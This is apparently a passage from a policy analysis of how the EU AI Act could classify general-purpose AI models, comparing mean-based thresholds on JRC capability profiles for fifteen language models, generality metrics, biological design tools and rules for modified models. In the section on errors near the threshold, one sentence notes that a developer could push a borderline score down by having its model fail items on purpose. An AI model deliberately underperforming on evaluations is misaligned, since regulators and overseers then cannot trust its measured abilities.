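| One serious gap: 3, 3, 3, 0.5 | 2.38 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 3 |

The specialist and the even model have the same arithmetic mean, so both would pass at a threshold of 2. The specialist would fail on the geometric and harmonic means. The harmonic mean is the strictest because it averages reciprocals, and a small score has a large reciprocal. The model with one gap passes on the arithmetic mean and on a rule requiring three domains out of four, but fails on the geometric and harmonic means.

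Raising the threshold to 4 makes extreme specialists less of a worry. A model scoring 1 in three domains would need 13 in the fourth to reach an arithmetic mean of 4, and 256 to reach a geometric mean of 4. Its harmonic mean could never exceed 1.33. The best model in the JRC study averages only a little over 5, so 13 is far out of reach. A milder specialist is harder to exclude. Scores of 6, 6, 2 and 2 give an arithmetic mean of exactly 4, a geometric mean of 3.46 and a harmonic mean of 3. This model would also pass a rule requiring at least 4 in two domains, as in Burden and colleagues' first example, but would fail one requiring it in three out of four, as they suggest later.

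Counting the domains that reach a threshold can also give odd results, because near misses don't count. If a system must score 4 in three out of four domains, one with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 qualifies, but one that scores 3.9 in every domain does not.

The choice of mean can greatly affect the result when a profile contains a zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean can hide a complete failure in one ability, and recalculates the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 in ten domains. The arithmetic mean is 58 percent, the geometric mean 16 percent and the harmonic mean 0. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its true geometric mean is also zero. Fourati gets 16 percent only by replacing that zero with one millionth. Replacing it with one hundredth would give about 39 percent, so the result mostly reflects an arbitrary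 constant.

Fourati proposes averaging over the range of means from harmonic to arithmetic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent. This avoids picking one mean, but the arbitrary constant still affects the answer, and a provider would struggle to see why its model had passed or failed.

A more basic ambiguity is whether to count the JRC's four domains or the six scales within them. Burden and colleagues describe their means as covering four domains, but when they try out the counting rule, they count up to six. Suppose a model scores 4.5 on both comprehension scales and both reasoning scales, and 3 on attention and on conceptualisation. Its average is 4.0 across the six scales but 3.75 across the four domains. With a threshold of 4.0, the model's legal status would depend on which average the official meant.

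### The rules applied to fifteen models

Burden and colleagues tried the rules on 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues had already tested. The last column below gives the share of the whole test battery that each model answered correctly, as reported by Zhou and colleagues. DeepSeek made its four distilled models by training small existing models on answers from R1, its large reasoning model.

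| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 84% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 77% |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 75% |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 71% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 68% |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 56% |
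| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 65% |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | 35% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | 46% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 38% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 41% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 22% |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 10% |

Eight models pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Every model gets the same classification under all three means at each of the 17 thresholds in the trial, which run from 1.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.25. Burden and colleagues reasonably conclude that the arithmetic mean is good enough for models like these, since it is the simplest.

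The paper's comments on the threshold are less convincing. It favours 4.0 because that seems to capture the models that users and experts consider truly general-purpose, and it gives GPT-4o as the example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 and fails. The highest tested threshold it passes is 3.75, which LLaMA-3.1-405B misses by 0.02.

A distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes at 4.0, although GPT-4o answered slightly more of the battery correctly. This is partly because the JRC domains leave out knowledge, where the distilled models are relatively weak. Token limits may also have contributed, since Zhou and colleagues let the distilled models and the two o1 models write up to 16,384 tokens per answer but stopped the others at 2,000. A calculation cut off at the limit would count as a failure, so GPT-4o's score could be a little too low.

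The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is harder to defend. It scores 2.30, so it would fail at every threshold that Burden and colleagues discuss seriously, yet almost any reader of the definition in Article 3(63) would call it general-purpose. In 2023, while legislators were negotiating the final text of that article, this family of models powered the free version of ChatGPT. The models wrote letters, summarised reports, translated and produced working code, often with mistakes.

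Those thresholds are also hard to reconcile with Recital 98, which uses a billion parameters as a guide. Every model in the table whose size is public has at least a billion parameters. Davinci-002 has 175 billion but scores lower (0.90) than LLaMA-3.2-1B (1.61), which only just reaches a billion. Burden and colleagues aimed to follow the recitals closely, but a threshold of 3.5 would exclude seven of the fifteen models.

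The range from 3 to 4 may have been chosen to limit how many models would qualify. That aim is sensible for the AI Act's upper tier, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't limit how many models can qualify.

### Why 4.0 is a demanding standard

Level 4 is meant for items that only one person in 1,000, or even 10,000, could solve, which is a very high standard for "competently". An office assistant who could do nothing harder than what one colleague in ten can do would still be competent at a lot of work.

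Burden and colleagues also mention a different standard, a human-normed score of 50 percent. If that means items that half of people can solve, it corresponds to level 0.3, because 10^(−0.3) is about a half. All 15 models would pass, including Babbage-002, which answered only a tenth of the battery correctly. Different definitions of competence could therefore put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 to 4.0, and the test scores cannot determine which is right.

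The European Commission already uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as its indicative line, but the JRC study's chart of ability against training compute does not offer a reliable check. The chart covers the LLaMA and DeepSeek models, and its axis labels run from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, which cannot be right for the LLaMA models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the usual formula and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for LLaMA-3.2-1B, the smallest of them, and 1.6 × 10^23 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, so both are past the last label. Meta trained the largest, with 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the last label.

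The corrected figures show that a model can be above the Commission's compute line and still have a low ability score. The chart, taken at face value, gives the opposite impression, that developers can reach high scores with far less compute than the line. LLaMA-3.2-3B is above the line and produces text, so the Commission would normally treat it as general-purpose, yet it scores only 2.35. LLaMA-3.2-1B is below the line and scores 1.61. An ability threshold that matched the Commission's treatment of both models would have to lie between their scores, at about 2. At 2.0, twelve of the fifteen models pass, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two models from one family are weak evidence for an exact threshold, but they suggest one well below 4.0.

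A threshold of 4.0 would also, oddly, exempt LLaMA-3.1-405B from both the ordinary duties and the heavier ones for the upper tier. The model is past the 10^25 FLOP line, but its score of 3.73 would be too low for it to count as general-purpose.

### No narrow model took the test

The three means agree so closely because all 15 models have fairly even profiles. When scores differ only a little, a useful approximation is

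harmonic mean ≈ arithmetic mean − variance / arithmetic mean

For GPT-4o, the gap of 0.06 between the two means implies a variance of about 0.23 and a standard deviation of about half a level. For the specialist with scores of 6, 1, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is more than four times as large. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the means would diverge for models with a serious weakness in some domain. Their sample contained no such model, so their results could not show whether the choice of mean matters in the cases where an official would most need to know.

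Without uneven models, the exercise mostly ranks chatbots by capability. Ranking the models by arithmetic mean gives nearly the same order as ranking them by correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Some agreement is inevitable because both figures come from the same answers, but the two orders should differ more if the profile measured breadth separately from level of capability.

The weather-forecasting model cannot take instructions, so it would be ruled out before the averages were considered. The thresholds have to classify the remaining models, such as a model trained only on code, a translation model that accepts instructions, or a chatbot that can answer questions about one company's products and little else. The JRC study has no results for any of these.

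A proper trial would include narrow models that accept instructions, and experts would have to agree on how to classify each model before seeing its scores. The trial would also need to be fairly large. If the test correctly classified all ten narrow models in a trial, its true rate of misclassifying narrow models as general could still be as high as 26 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. With thirty narrow models and no errors, the limit falls to about 10 percent.

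Such a trial would also help with choosing the threshold. An official who knew how likely a model with a given score is to be general could apply a standard rule from decision theory:

classify as general-purpose if probability of being general > A / (A + B)

An official should classify a model as general if the probability that it is general exceeds *A*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* is the harm from wrongly including a narrow model and *B* is the harm from wrongly leaving out a general one. If leaving out a general model is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent. Legislators can debate how bad each error is, but the probability can only be estimated from test results for both narrow and general models.

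### Errors near the threshold

GPT-4o is 0.10 below the 4.0 threshold and the distilled 14B model is 0.13 above it. The JRC study gives no margins of error, but there are reasons to think they would be at least this large. Each ability score comes from a curve fitted to at most five success rates, one per demand level. Zhou and colleagues give half the weight in that fit to their assumption that every model fails at level 20. Other language models graded the answers, and a manual check of 100 grades found 98 correct. A developer could also shift a borderline score by having its model fail some items on purpose.

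Random error alone could change many results. If each domain score has a typical error of 0.2 levels and the errors are independent, the average of four domains has a typical error of 0.1. If GPT-4o's true average were 3.90, it would then pass a 4.0 threshold about 16 percent of the time, and the distilled 14B model would fail about 10 percent of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the same items often count toward several domain scores. If the errors were perfectly correlated, these rates would rise to 31 and 26 percent.

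The choice of rule affects how often errors matter. Take a model with a true score of 4.1 in every domain, which ought to pass at 4.0 under any of the rules, and assume independent errors of 0.2 again:

| Rule | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of at least 4 | 84% |
| At least three of four domains at 4 | 64% |
| All four domains at 4 | 23% |

When scores are averaged, a lucky score in one domain can offset an unlucky one in another, but if a model must pass all four domains, one unlucky score is enough to fail it. Burden and colleagues find a similar fragility in their own trial, where slightly changing the number of domains required reclassifies several models. They warn that small differences near the threshold are hard for any rule to handle, and that developers might exploit some of them.

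Testing a borderline model repeatedly would reduce random error, but not consistent bias from, for example, unequal limits on answer length. An official would have to set such conditions before testing began.

### Setting the number and keeping it up to date

Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the competent authority, because the right standard depends on how the law is interpreted as well as on test results. This is fair, since no experiment can show how good a translation must be before it counts as competent, but it leaves their procedure without its most important value. They suggest that the authority publish any threshold it sets, along with its reasons, and review it periodically as models improve.

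Models have improved quickly on this scale. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, released in July 2024, scores 3.73. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, released six months later, scores 3.68 with less than a fiftieth as many parameters. By late 2026 leading models were far ahead of o1, the only model in the JRC study to pass at 4.5. A great many models would now pass a threshold that four of fifteen passed in 2025.

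An increase in the number of models that pass the threshold is not a good reason to raise it. If more models can competently do a wide range of tasks, more models are general-purpose in the sense of Article 3(63). Raising the threshold each year to keep the class small would eventually reclassify a model like GPT-4o as narrow, even though the model had not changed. A moving threshold suits the upper tier, whose definition refers to the most advanced models of the day.

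Changes in the measuring instrument are a better reason to revise the threshold. Leaked items may inflate scores, and a newer model might rate the same items differently from GPT-4o. If its ratings averaged half a level lower, every ability score would fall by about half a level, and the authority would have to lower the threshold by the same amount to keep the standard unchanged.

### Measuring spread separately from level

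An average mixes how high the scores are with how evenly they are distributed. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published a measure that separates the two in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Zhou and colleagues mention that ability profiles could be used in a generality metric, but the JRC study does not use one.

The measure starts from a curve showing a subject's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under that curve. The other ingredient, *M*, is a similar area in which each success counts in proportion to its difficulty:

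capability = ∫ success(h) dh

M = ∫ h × success(h) dh

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

A subject that solves everything up to difficulty *c* and nothing beyond it has a capability of *c* and an *M* of c²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Another subject can have the same capability by solving some harder problems and missing some easier ones, which raises *M* and therefore the spread.

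Unlike the arithmetic mean, the measure distinguishes the specialist with 6, 1, 1 and 1 from the even model. Suppose that the battery has equally many items from each domain at every level, and that the specialist solves every item up to its ability in that domain and none above it. It solves all items up to level 1 and a quarter of the items from level 1 to level 6. Its capability is 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25, *M* is 4.875 and the spread is 2.17. The even model also has a capability of 2.25, but its spread is 0.

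There is some evidence that the measure works on real specialists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that fitted their method and missed easier ones that didn't. The puzzles are all one kind of task, however, so this is a small-scale version of the distinction the law needs. The JRC trial contains no comparable result. When 496 people solved mazes in another test, generality and capability were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the two measures can provide different information.

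Real success rates fall gradually as items get harder, which complicates the use of spread on capability profiles. If every domain has equal weight at every level, the formula splits exactly into two parts:

spread² = average of the squared spreads within domains + variance of the domain scores

The falling curve in the earlier logic example has a spread of about 1.4 on its own, and adding GPT-4o's unevenness between domains would raise that only to about 1.5. For a typical chatbot, the measure would mostly reflect how sharply success drops with difficulty. A model that performs erratically but equally well across domains could therefore get the same result as a mildly specialized one.

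Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would probably count this as a strength, because they distrust predefined domains. They describe two imaginary agents that average 0.625 across six tasks. One has similar scores on all six, yet fails every item in a category that cuts across the tasks. The other solves the easy items reliably and fails the hard ones, so its task scores vary widely. Comparing task scores would make the first agent look more general, but their measure rates the second as more general. If a regulator has chosen the wrong domains, a measure that does not rely on them could still detect a weakness, provided the difficulty ratings are trustworthy.

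However, spread has a serious defect as a test for Article 3(63), because a model can look narrower after it improves. Suppose a model solves everything up to level 4 in all four domains, and its developer then raises one domain to 7. The spread rises from 0 to 1.30, although the model can still do everything it did before. A legal limit on spread would let a developer take a general model out of the class by making it much better at mathematics. The JRC results seem to show the same problem. Judging by the gaps between the means, o1's domain scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's about 0.3, so GPT-3.5-Turbo would count as the more general model on evenness alone.

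Counting domains avoids this, because an improvement can never reduce the count. Its two settings also match the wording of the law, with *t* standing for "competently" and *N* for "a wide range". Counting is more sensitive to measurement error than averaging, but that matters less when the threshold is low, since most modern chatbots would score well above it. With a threshold of about 2 in three of the four domains, GPT-4o would pass easily and GPT-3.5-Turbo probably would too, while the specialist with 6, 1, 1 and 1 would fail. We won't know whether real narrow models would also fail until someone tests a few.

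## Whether generality tracks the risks that regulation targets

An official could determine whether a model is general by counting domains, but the count would not explain why generality should matter. Duties that depend on breadth make sense only if broad models share some risk that narrow models mostly lack.

### Reasons to regulate broad models as a class

A company that builds a tenant-screening model knows who will use it and whom it could harm. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't, because other companies decide later what to build with it. The law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, so telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. If legal duties began only when someone used a model for a particular purpose,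 the original developer might have very few, although it knows the training data best and can correct the model itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies building on a model need to understand its capabilities to make a working product and to meet their own duties.

Testing a model for its intended purpose is also much harder when it has no single purpose. An evaluator can test a loan model on past loans that the developer kept out of the training data, comparing its predictions with what the borrowers did. This test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and others can repeat it. Evaluators of a chatbot have to use benchmarks of general abilities instead. Wang and colleagues observe that these benchmarks often bear little resemblance to real work, and that a model can behave very differently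 after someone fine-tunes it (trains it further) or changes its instructions.

That is a reason to regulate the model itself, but also to doubt that testing the model will reveal its dangers. Wang and colleagues emphasise this doubt. They criticise SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it would have made developers judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm, which depends heavily on how people later use it. They may be a little too pessimistic about testing, because the demand levels that Zhou and colleagues used predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks moderately well, though success is probably easier to predict than harm.

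The third reason is that a flaw in one model can affect many products. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If each uses its own model, about ten will be flawed, and hardly ever more than 20. If they all share one model and any flaw would come from it, there is a 99 percent chance that none is flawed and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are. The average is ten in both cases, but if the shared model is flawed, nobody has a working alternative.

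The risk from a shared flaw depends on how many products use the flawed component, which is not the same as how many tasks the component can do. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, mention SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. That is all it does, yet virtually all modern complex software relies on it, so a flaw in it could spread further than a flaw in most chatbots. Broad models are more likely to be used in many products, but a regulator worried about shared flaws could count the products directly.

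### The objection that generality is a poor target

Wang and colleagues argue that generality makes AI systems "a poor regulatory target". Systems that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants all help to make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about bias, privacy and the right to an explanation, and one set of rules can cover them all. A chatbot, by contrast, might write children's stories, draft legal documents or produce code, with the respective risks of unsuitable content, invented citations and security holes. These uses share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which are poor indicators of any of the harms. Rules for the model therefore end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

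Wang and colleagues also warn that companies adapt to technical definitions. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, producing crops with similar commercial traits and possibly comparable or greater risks. Wang and colleagues would therefore regulate uses and consequences, and would use technical criteria only when other rules are impractical, when the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits outweigh the costs.

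The objection is strong against using breadth to decide who must guard against a specific danger. It is weaker against the European duties for ordinary general-purpose models, which mostly concern documentation. A bank and a children's publisher face different risks from the same chatbot, but both need to know what it was trained on and where it tends to fail. Wang and colleagues accept that the original developers should keep some responsibility, because there are few of them and they control the core of the system.

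El-Mhamdi and colleagues think general systems should face stricter rules than specialised ones. They complain that the AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist. The analogy doesn't account for the Act's high-risk duties, which depend on what a system is used for. A company that builds a hiring system on a chatbot still has to meet the rules for hiring systems.

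They also argue that general models are harder to secure, for three reasons:

- More parameters make it harder to protect private training data and to filter out data that attackers have planted.
- Longer inputs give attackers more room to talk a model out of its restrictions.
- More varied training data makes sensitive or malicious material harder to find.

Only the third problem follows fairly directly from breadth. A forecasting model with billions of parameters would have the first, and a model that only summarises whole books would have the second.

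Their attempt to define generality has the same problem as Article 3(63). If a social media platform uses a language model to translate posts, the use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", and the model looks more or less general depending on the description. They also mention a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by revenue. By that test, BlackRock's trading software would count as more general than a language model. They settle on measuring generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, using the functions in its programming interface as a guide.

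A clear advantage of classifying systems by what outsiders can request is that a video recommender counts as specialised even if it has a trillion parameters. But the interface is a poor guide for the models that most need classifying. A chatbot may offer a single function, continuing text, and still let users request thousands of tasks.

### Narrow but hazardous: biological design models

Biological design models learn from DNA, protein and other biological data to predict or generate biological molecules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, gives the well-known example of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure and interactions of molecules. These models help researchers develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but they also worry biosecurity experts, for a different reason than chatbots do. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen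 U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, language models could soon give novices the information they lack, while future design tools could help someone make a more harmful or even novel agent. In August 2026, Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research in this area was moving faster than regulation.

Turning a biological design on a computer into a weapon takes much more work. Somebody has to make the DNA and test it, and many designs may not work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Candace S.Y. (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, adds that the risk depends on the user's expertise and intent, access to laboratory tools and materials, and the safeguards in place.

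The United States once had a separate compute threshold for biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that biological models would therefore get more oversight than more general ones. The EU later chose the same number, but uses it to help identify general models rather than to single out a narrow group for extra oversight.

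Even a threshold that low may not have suited biological design tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had warned that rules designed for large language models may work less well for these tools, which take less computing power to train and which developers often release openly. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

American policy has since concentrated on the laboratory. The July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders and customers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Two policies followed in 2026:

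- The July policy on high-risk life sciences research covers plans to create a dangerous agent that somebody designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including building the design models, unless an entity of concern is involved.
- The policy of 5 November requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers.

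The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy puts duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on developers of design tools. It also reports a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that current screening could miss novel sequences designed by AI. The purchasing rule does not bind laboratories without federal funding. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, 2026) describes a bill that would make suppliers screen all orders and customers. It finds no biological safeguards in the White House's March 2026 proposal for AI legislation, and notes that the June 2026 order on reviewing advanced models is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity.

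British proposals address the tools more directly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes an option in which the government would identify the riskiest design tools, require risk assessments, and give only researchers with relevant expertise unrestricted access. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that such narrow tools probably need different measures from frontier models, and that the government should monitor them by regularly reviewing the scientific literature.

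The EU requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess biological risk, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. A protein model normally doesn't count as general-purpose, so its provider has no such duty, whatever the model can design. California has a similar gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists expert-level help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks the law covers, but the law applies only to frontier models, and a protein model trained only on sequences probably isn't even a foundation model. For biological risk, the line between narrow and general leaves some of the most worrying models unregulated.

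### General but weak: small language models

LLaMA-3.2-1B, by contrast, will attempt a wide range of tasks, such as writing a poem, drafting a contract or doing a sum, but it failed most of the test battery.

In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a language model that was trained with 10^22 FLOP and cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. It concludes that the model is not general-purpose. This is true but unhelpful, because the example assumes what a provider would need to establish. The Commission also explains why it raised the compute threshold after its draft. Several of the draft's reference models fell below 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission later judged them unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. That is a sensible reason to exempt their developers from the paperwork, but it doesn't show that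 the models lacked generality.

A model this weak gives little help with anything difficult, so its breadth is a bad reason to impose heavy safety duties. But some harms need little skill. Wang and colleagues cite misinformation bots as an example of what compute thresholds can miss, and someone who wants ten thousand misleading posts doesn't need them to be well written. Small models are also cheap enough to put into many products. Companies that do this arguably need to know their model's limits more than companies using a strong model, because they will run into those limits sooner. Documentation duties therefore make sense for weak general models even where safety testing would be excessive.

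### Classifying the model or the system

A system can also be broad when every model inside it is narrow. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that, in principle, any general capability is a combination of very many specialised operations. An app could offer a menu containing a transcriber, a translator, an image sharpener, a chess engine and a weather model, and its maker could keep adding more. Under the AI Act, the app would be an AI system with no general-purpose model in it, so nobody would have the duties that come with such a model.

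The reasons for regulating breadth seem hardly to apply to a system built from separate narrow parts, such as a chess engine and a translator. Each part has a testable purpose, and a flaw in the chess engine does not affect the translations. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend building systems this way. The designer can give each part only the access it needs, which limits the damage if an attacker takes control of it. The translator, for example, can read text but cannot open files or reach the internet. A chatbot is different because a single network does all the work and users can ask it for anything.

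A language model could replace the menu and decide which part to use. Even if it can't forecast the weather itself, it can report tomorrow's frost in Oslo by calling the forecasting model, so its breadth depends on its tools. The same arrangement can increase a hazard. According to Candace S.Y., AI agents can already coordinate research tasks with many steps. An agent that operates a biological design model could combine the chatbot's explanations with the specialist model's designs. Testing the two models separately would understate what they can do together.

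A second external study for the JRC, by the same four researchers who proposed the capability profiles, treats tools as part of the system rather than the model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue that better prompts, tools and software that organises a model's steps can improve results without changing the underlying model, but that training a model to use tools does change it. Under this distinction, a test without tools could classify a modest model as narrow even though everyone who uses it gets a broad assistant.

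There are still practical reasons to keep the legal duties on the model. One model may be part of hundreds of systems, and officials could not test them all. The guidelines also make the duties hard to avoid by building a model into a product. A provider that puts its own general-purpose model into its own system has the duties for both the model and the system. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company sells a system containing it inside the EU, the developer is still the model's provider. If the developer clearly excluded the EU market, the company selling the system becomes the model's provider instead.

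A reasonable compromise would be to classify the model but test it with the tools its developer supplies. Even then, hazards need more than one test. GovAI finds that biological evaluations have mostly focused on standard public release and have less consistently covered arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which can materially change the risk from the same model.

Breadth is therefore a good guide to the risk that companies build on a model without knowing where it fails. It is a rougher guide to how far a single flaw could spread, since narrow components can be just as widely used. It is almost useless for judging whether a model could help design a pathogen, so that danger needs its own test for both narrow and general models.

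### When a modified model changes class

Companies often adapt general-purpose models that others have built, and the AI Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes a provider. The European Commission considers it one only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

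A third of the original model's training compute is a high threshold for fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters the same, so by the usual formula a third of the compute means about a third of the data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of customer emails uses one five-thousandth of that amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative threshold so that adapting a small model is treated like adapting a large one.

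If modifiers cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, their limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise. These substitutes can be far stricter than the normal rule. For example, if a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24. If the developer keeps the figure secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^22, which is 90 times lower.

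A modifier who crosses the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification and its data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the upper tier's duties and has to notify the Commission.

The amount of compute used to modify a model can be a poor guide to how much the model's abilities change. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them. A short round of fine-tuning could turn a chatbot into something that only sorts emails, and the one-third rule would miss the change. The rule would also miss quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory and can weaken the model, because compute doesn't measure how strongly quantisation has been applied.

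Who makes the change also matters. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider updates its documentation instead of starting again. Wang and colleagues likewise still count a model as general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it for a single prediction task, because it still relies on what it learned in its broad training. On a purely functional reading of Article 3(63), however, a model that can now do only one thing competently should no longer count as general-purpose, even if it began that way.

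**Comparing behaviour before and after.** Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly. A tester would draw up the capability profile in the JRC's four domains before and after the change, and add up the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses:

distance = |change in domain 1| + … + |change in domain 4|

They prefer the sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a company that alters a model in many small steps will reach the same total as one that does it all at once. They set no threshold and regard it as a policy choice.

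Two invented examples show what an official can and can't learn from the distance. The last column applies the rule that a general model should score at least 2 in three of the four domains.

| Change | Before | After | Distance | Still general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved throughout | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Specialised | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 6 | No |

Both models have changed by the same amount, but only one has changed class. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not address when a model stops being general-purpose. To find out, an official should apply the classification rule again to the model's new profile.

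Measurement error sets a lower limit on any threshold. If each domain score has a typical independent error of 0.2 levels, testing an unchanged model twice will give two sets of scores with an average distance of about 0.9 between them.

Their alternative compares the answers to individual questions, because two versions of a model can have the same profile but get different questions right. It corrects for chance agreement, just as researchers correct apes' scores for guessing.

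Suppose both versions answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 90 percent of all the questions. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65 percent. The similarity is therefore 0.71, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose status concerns a wide range of tasks. For hazards, comparing answers may be better. Fine-tuning a model into an expert on dangerous pathogens might barely change its four domain scores, which leave out knowledge, but comparing its answers to questions on that subject would show the change.

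Full testing after every modification would be a burden, so they also suggest experiments to find signs of change that are easier to measure. For example, researchers could compress several small models to different degrees and check whether the amount of compression predicts the change in profile. The Commission's one-third figure is based on an expectation that this much extra training will change a model significantly, and similar experiments could test that.

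**California's unsettled question.** California counts later fine-tuning toward its compute line, but it is less clear what happens when a different company does that work. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to require that company to include the original developer's compute. Suppose a company spends 10^22 operations adapting an open model that took 2 × 10^26 to train:

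| Rule | What counts | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| EU, one third | 10^22, against a limit of 6.7 × 10^25 | Not a provider of the model |
| California, cumulative | Just over 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer |
| California, own compute only | 10^22 | Not a frontier developer |

Curl's example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know whether it had, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. The rules could also cover smaller companies, since the revenue test exempts them from only some of the duties. But if only a company's own compute counts, firms such as Cursor and Harvey could offer products close to the frontier with little oversight.

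Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt Airbnb, but officials would have to decide what "substantial" means for every software company that also trains models. A version of the European one-third rule would be easier to apply. It would exempt Cursor and Harvey as well as Airbnb, unless they did extensive further training. That exemption is easier to accept if the original developer already has to meet California's duties for the same model.

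## Graded rules that replace or supplement a single line

Under a single line, a provider has either all the duties of the general-purpose class or none of them, even if its model falls very close to the line. The provider of a weak chatbot can therefore have the same paperwork as the provider of a leading one, while the provider of a hazardous protein model can have none. Graded rules let a legislature match duties more closely to what a model can do, where it is used or who built it, but officials then have more to measure.

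### Levels, profiles and tiers

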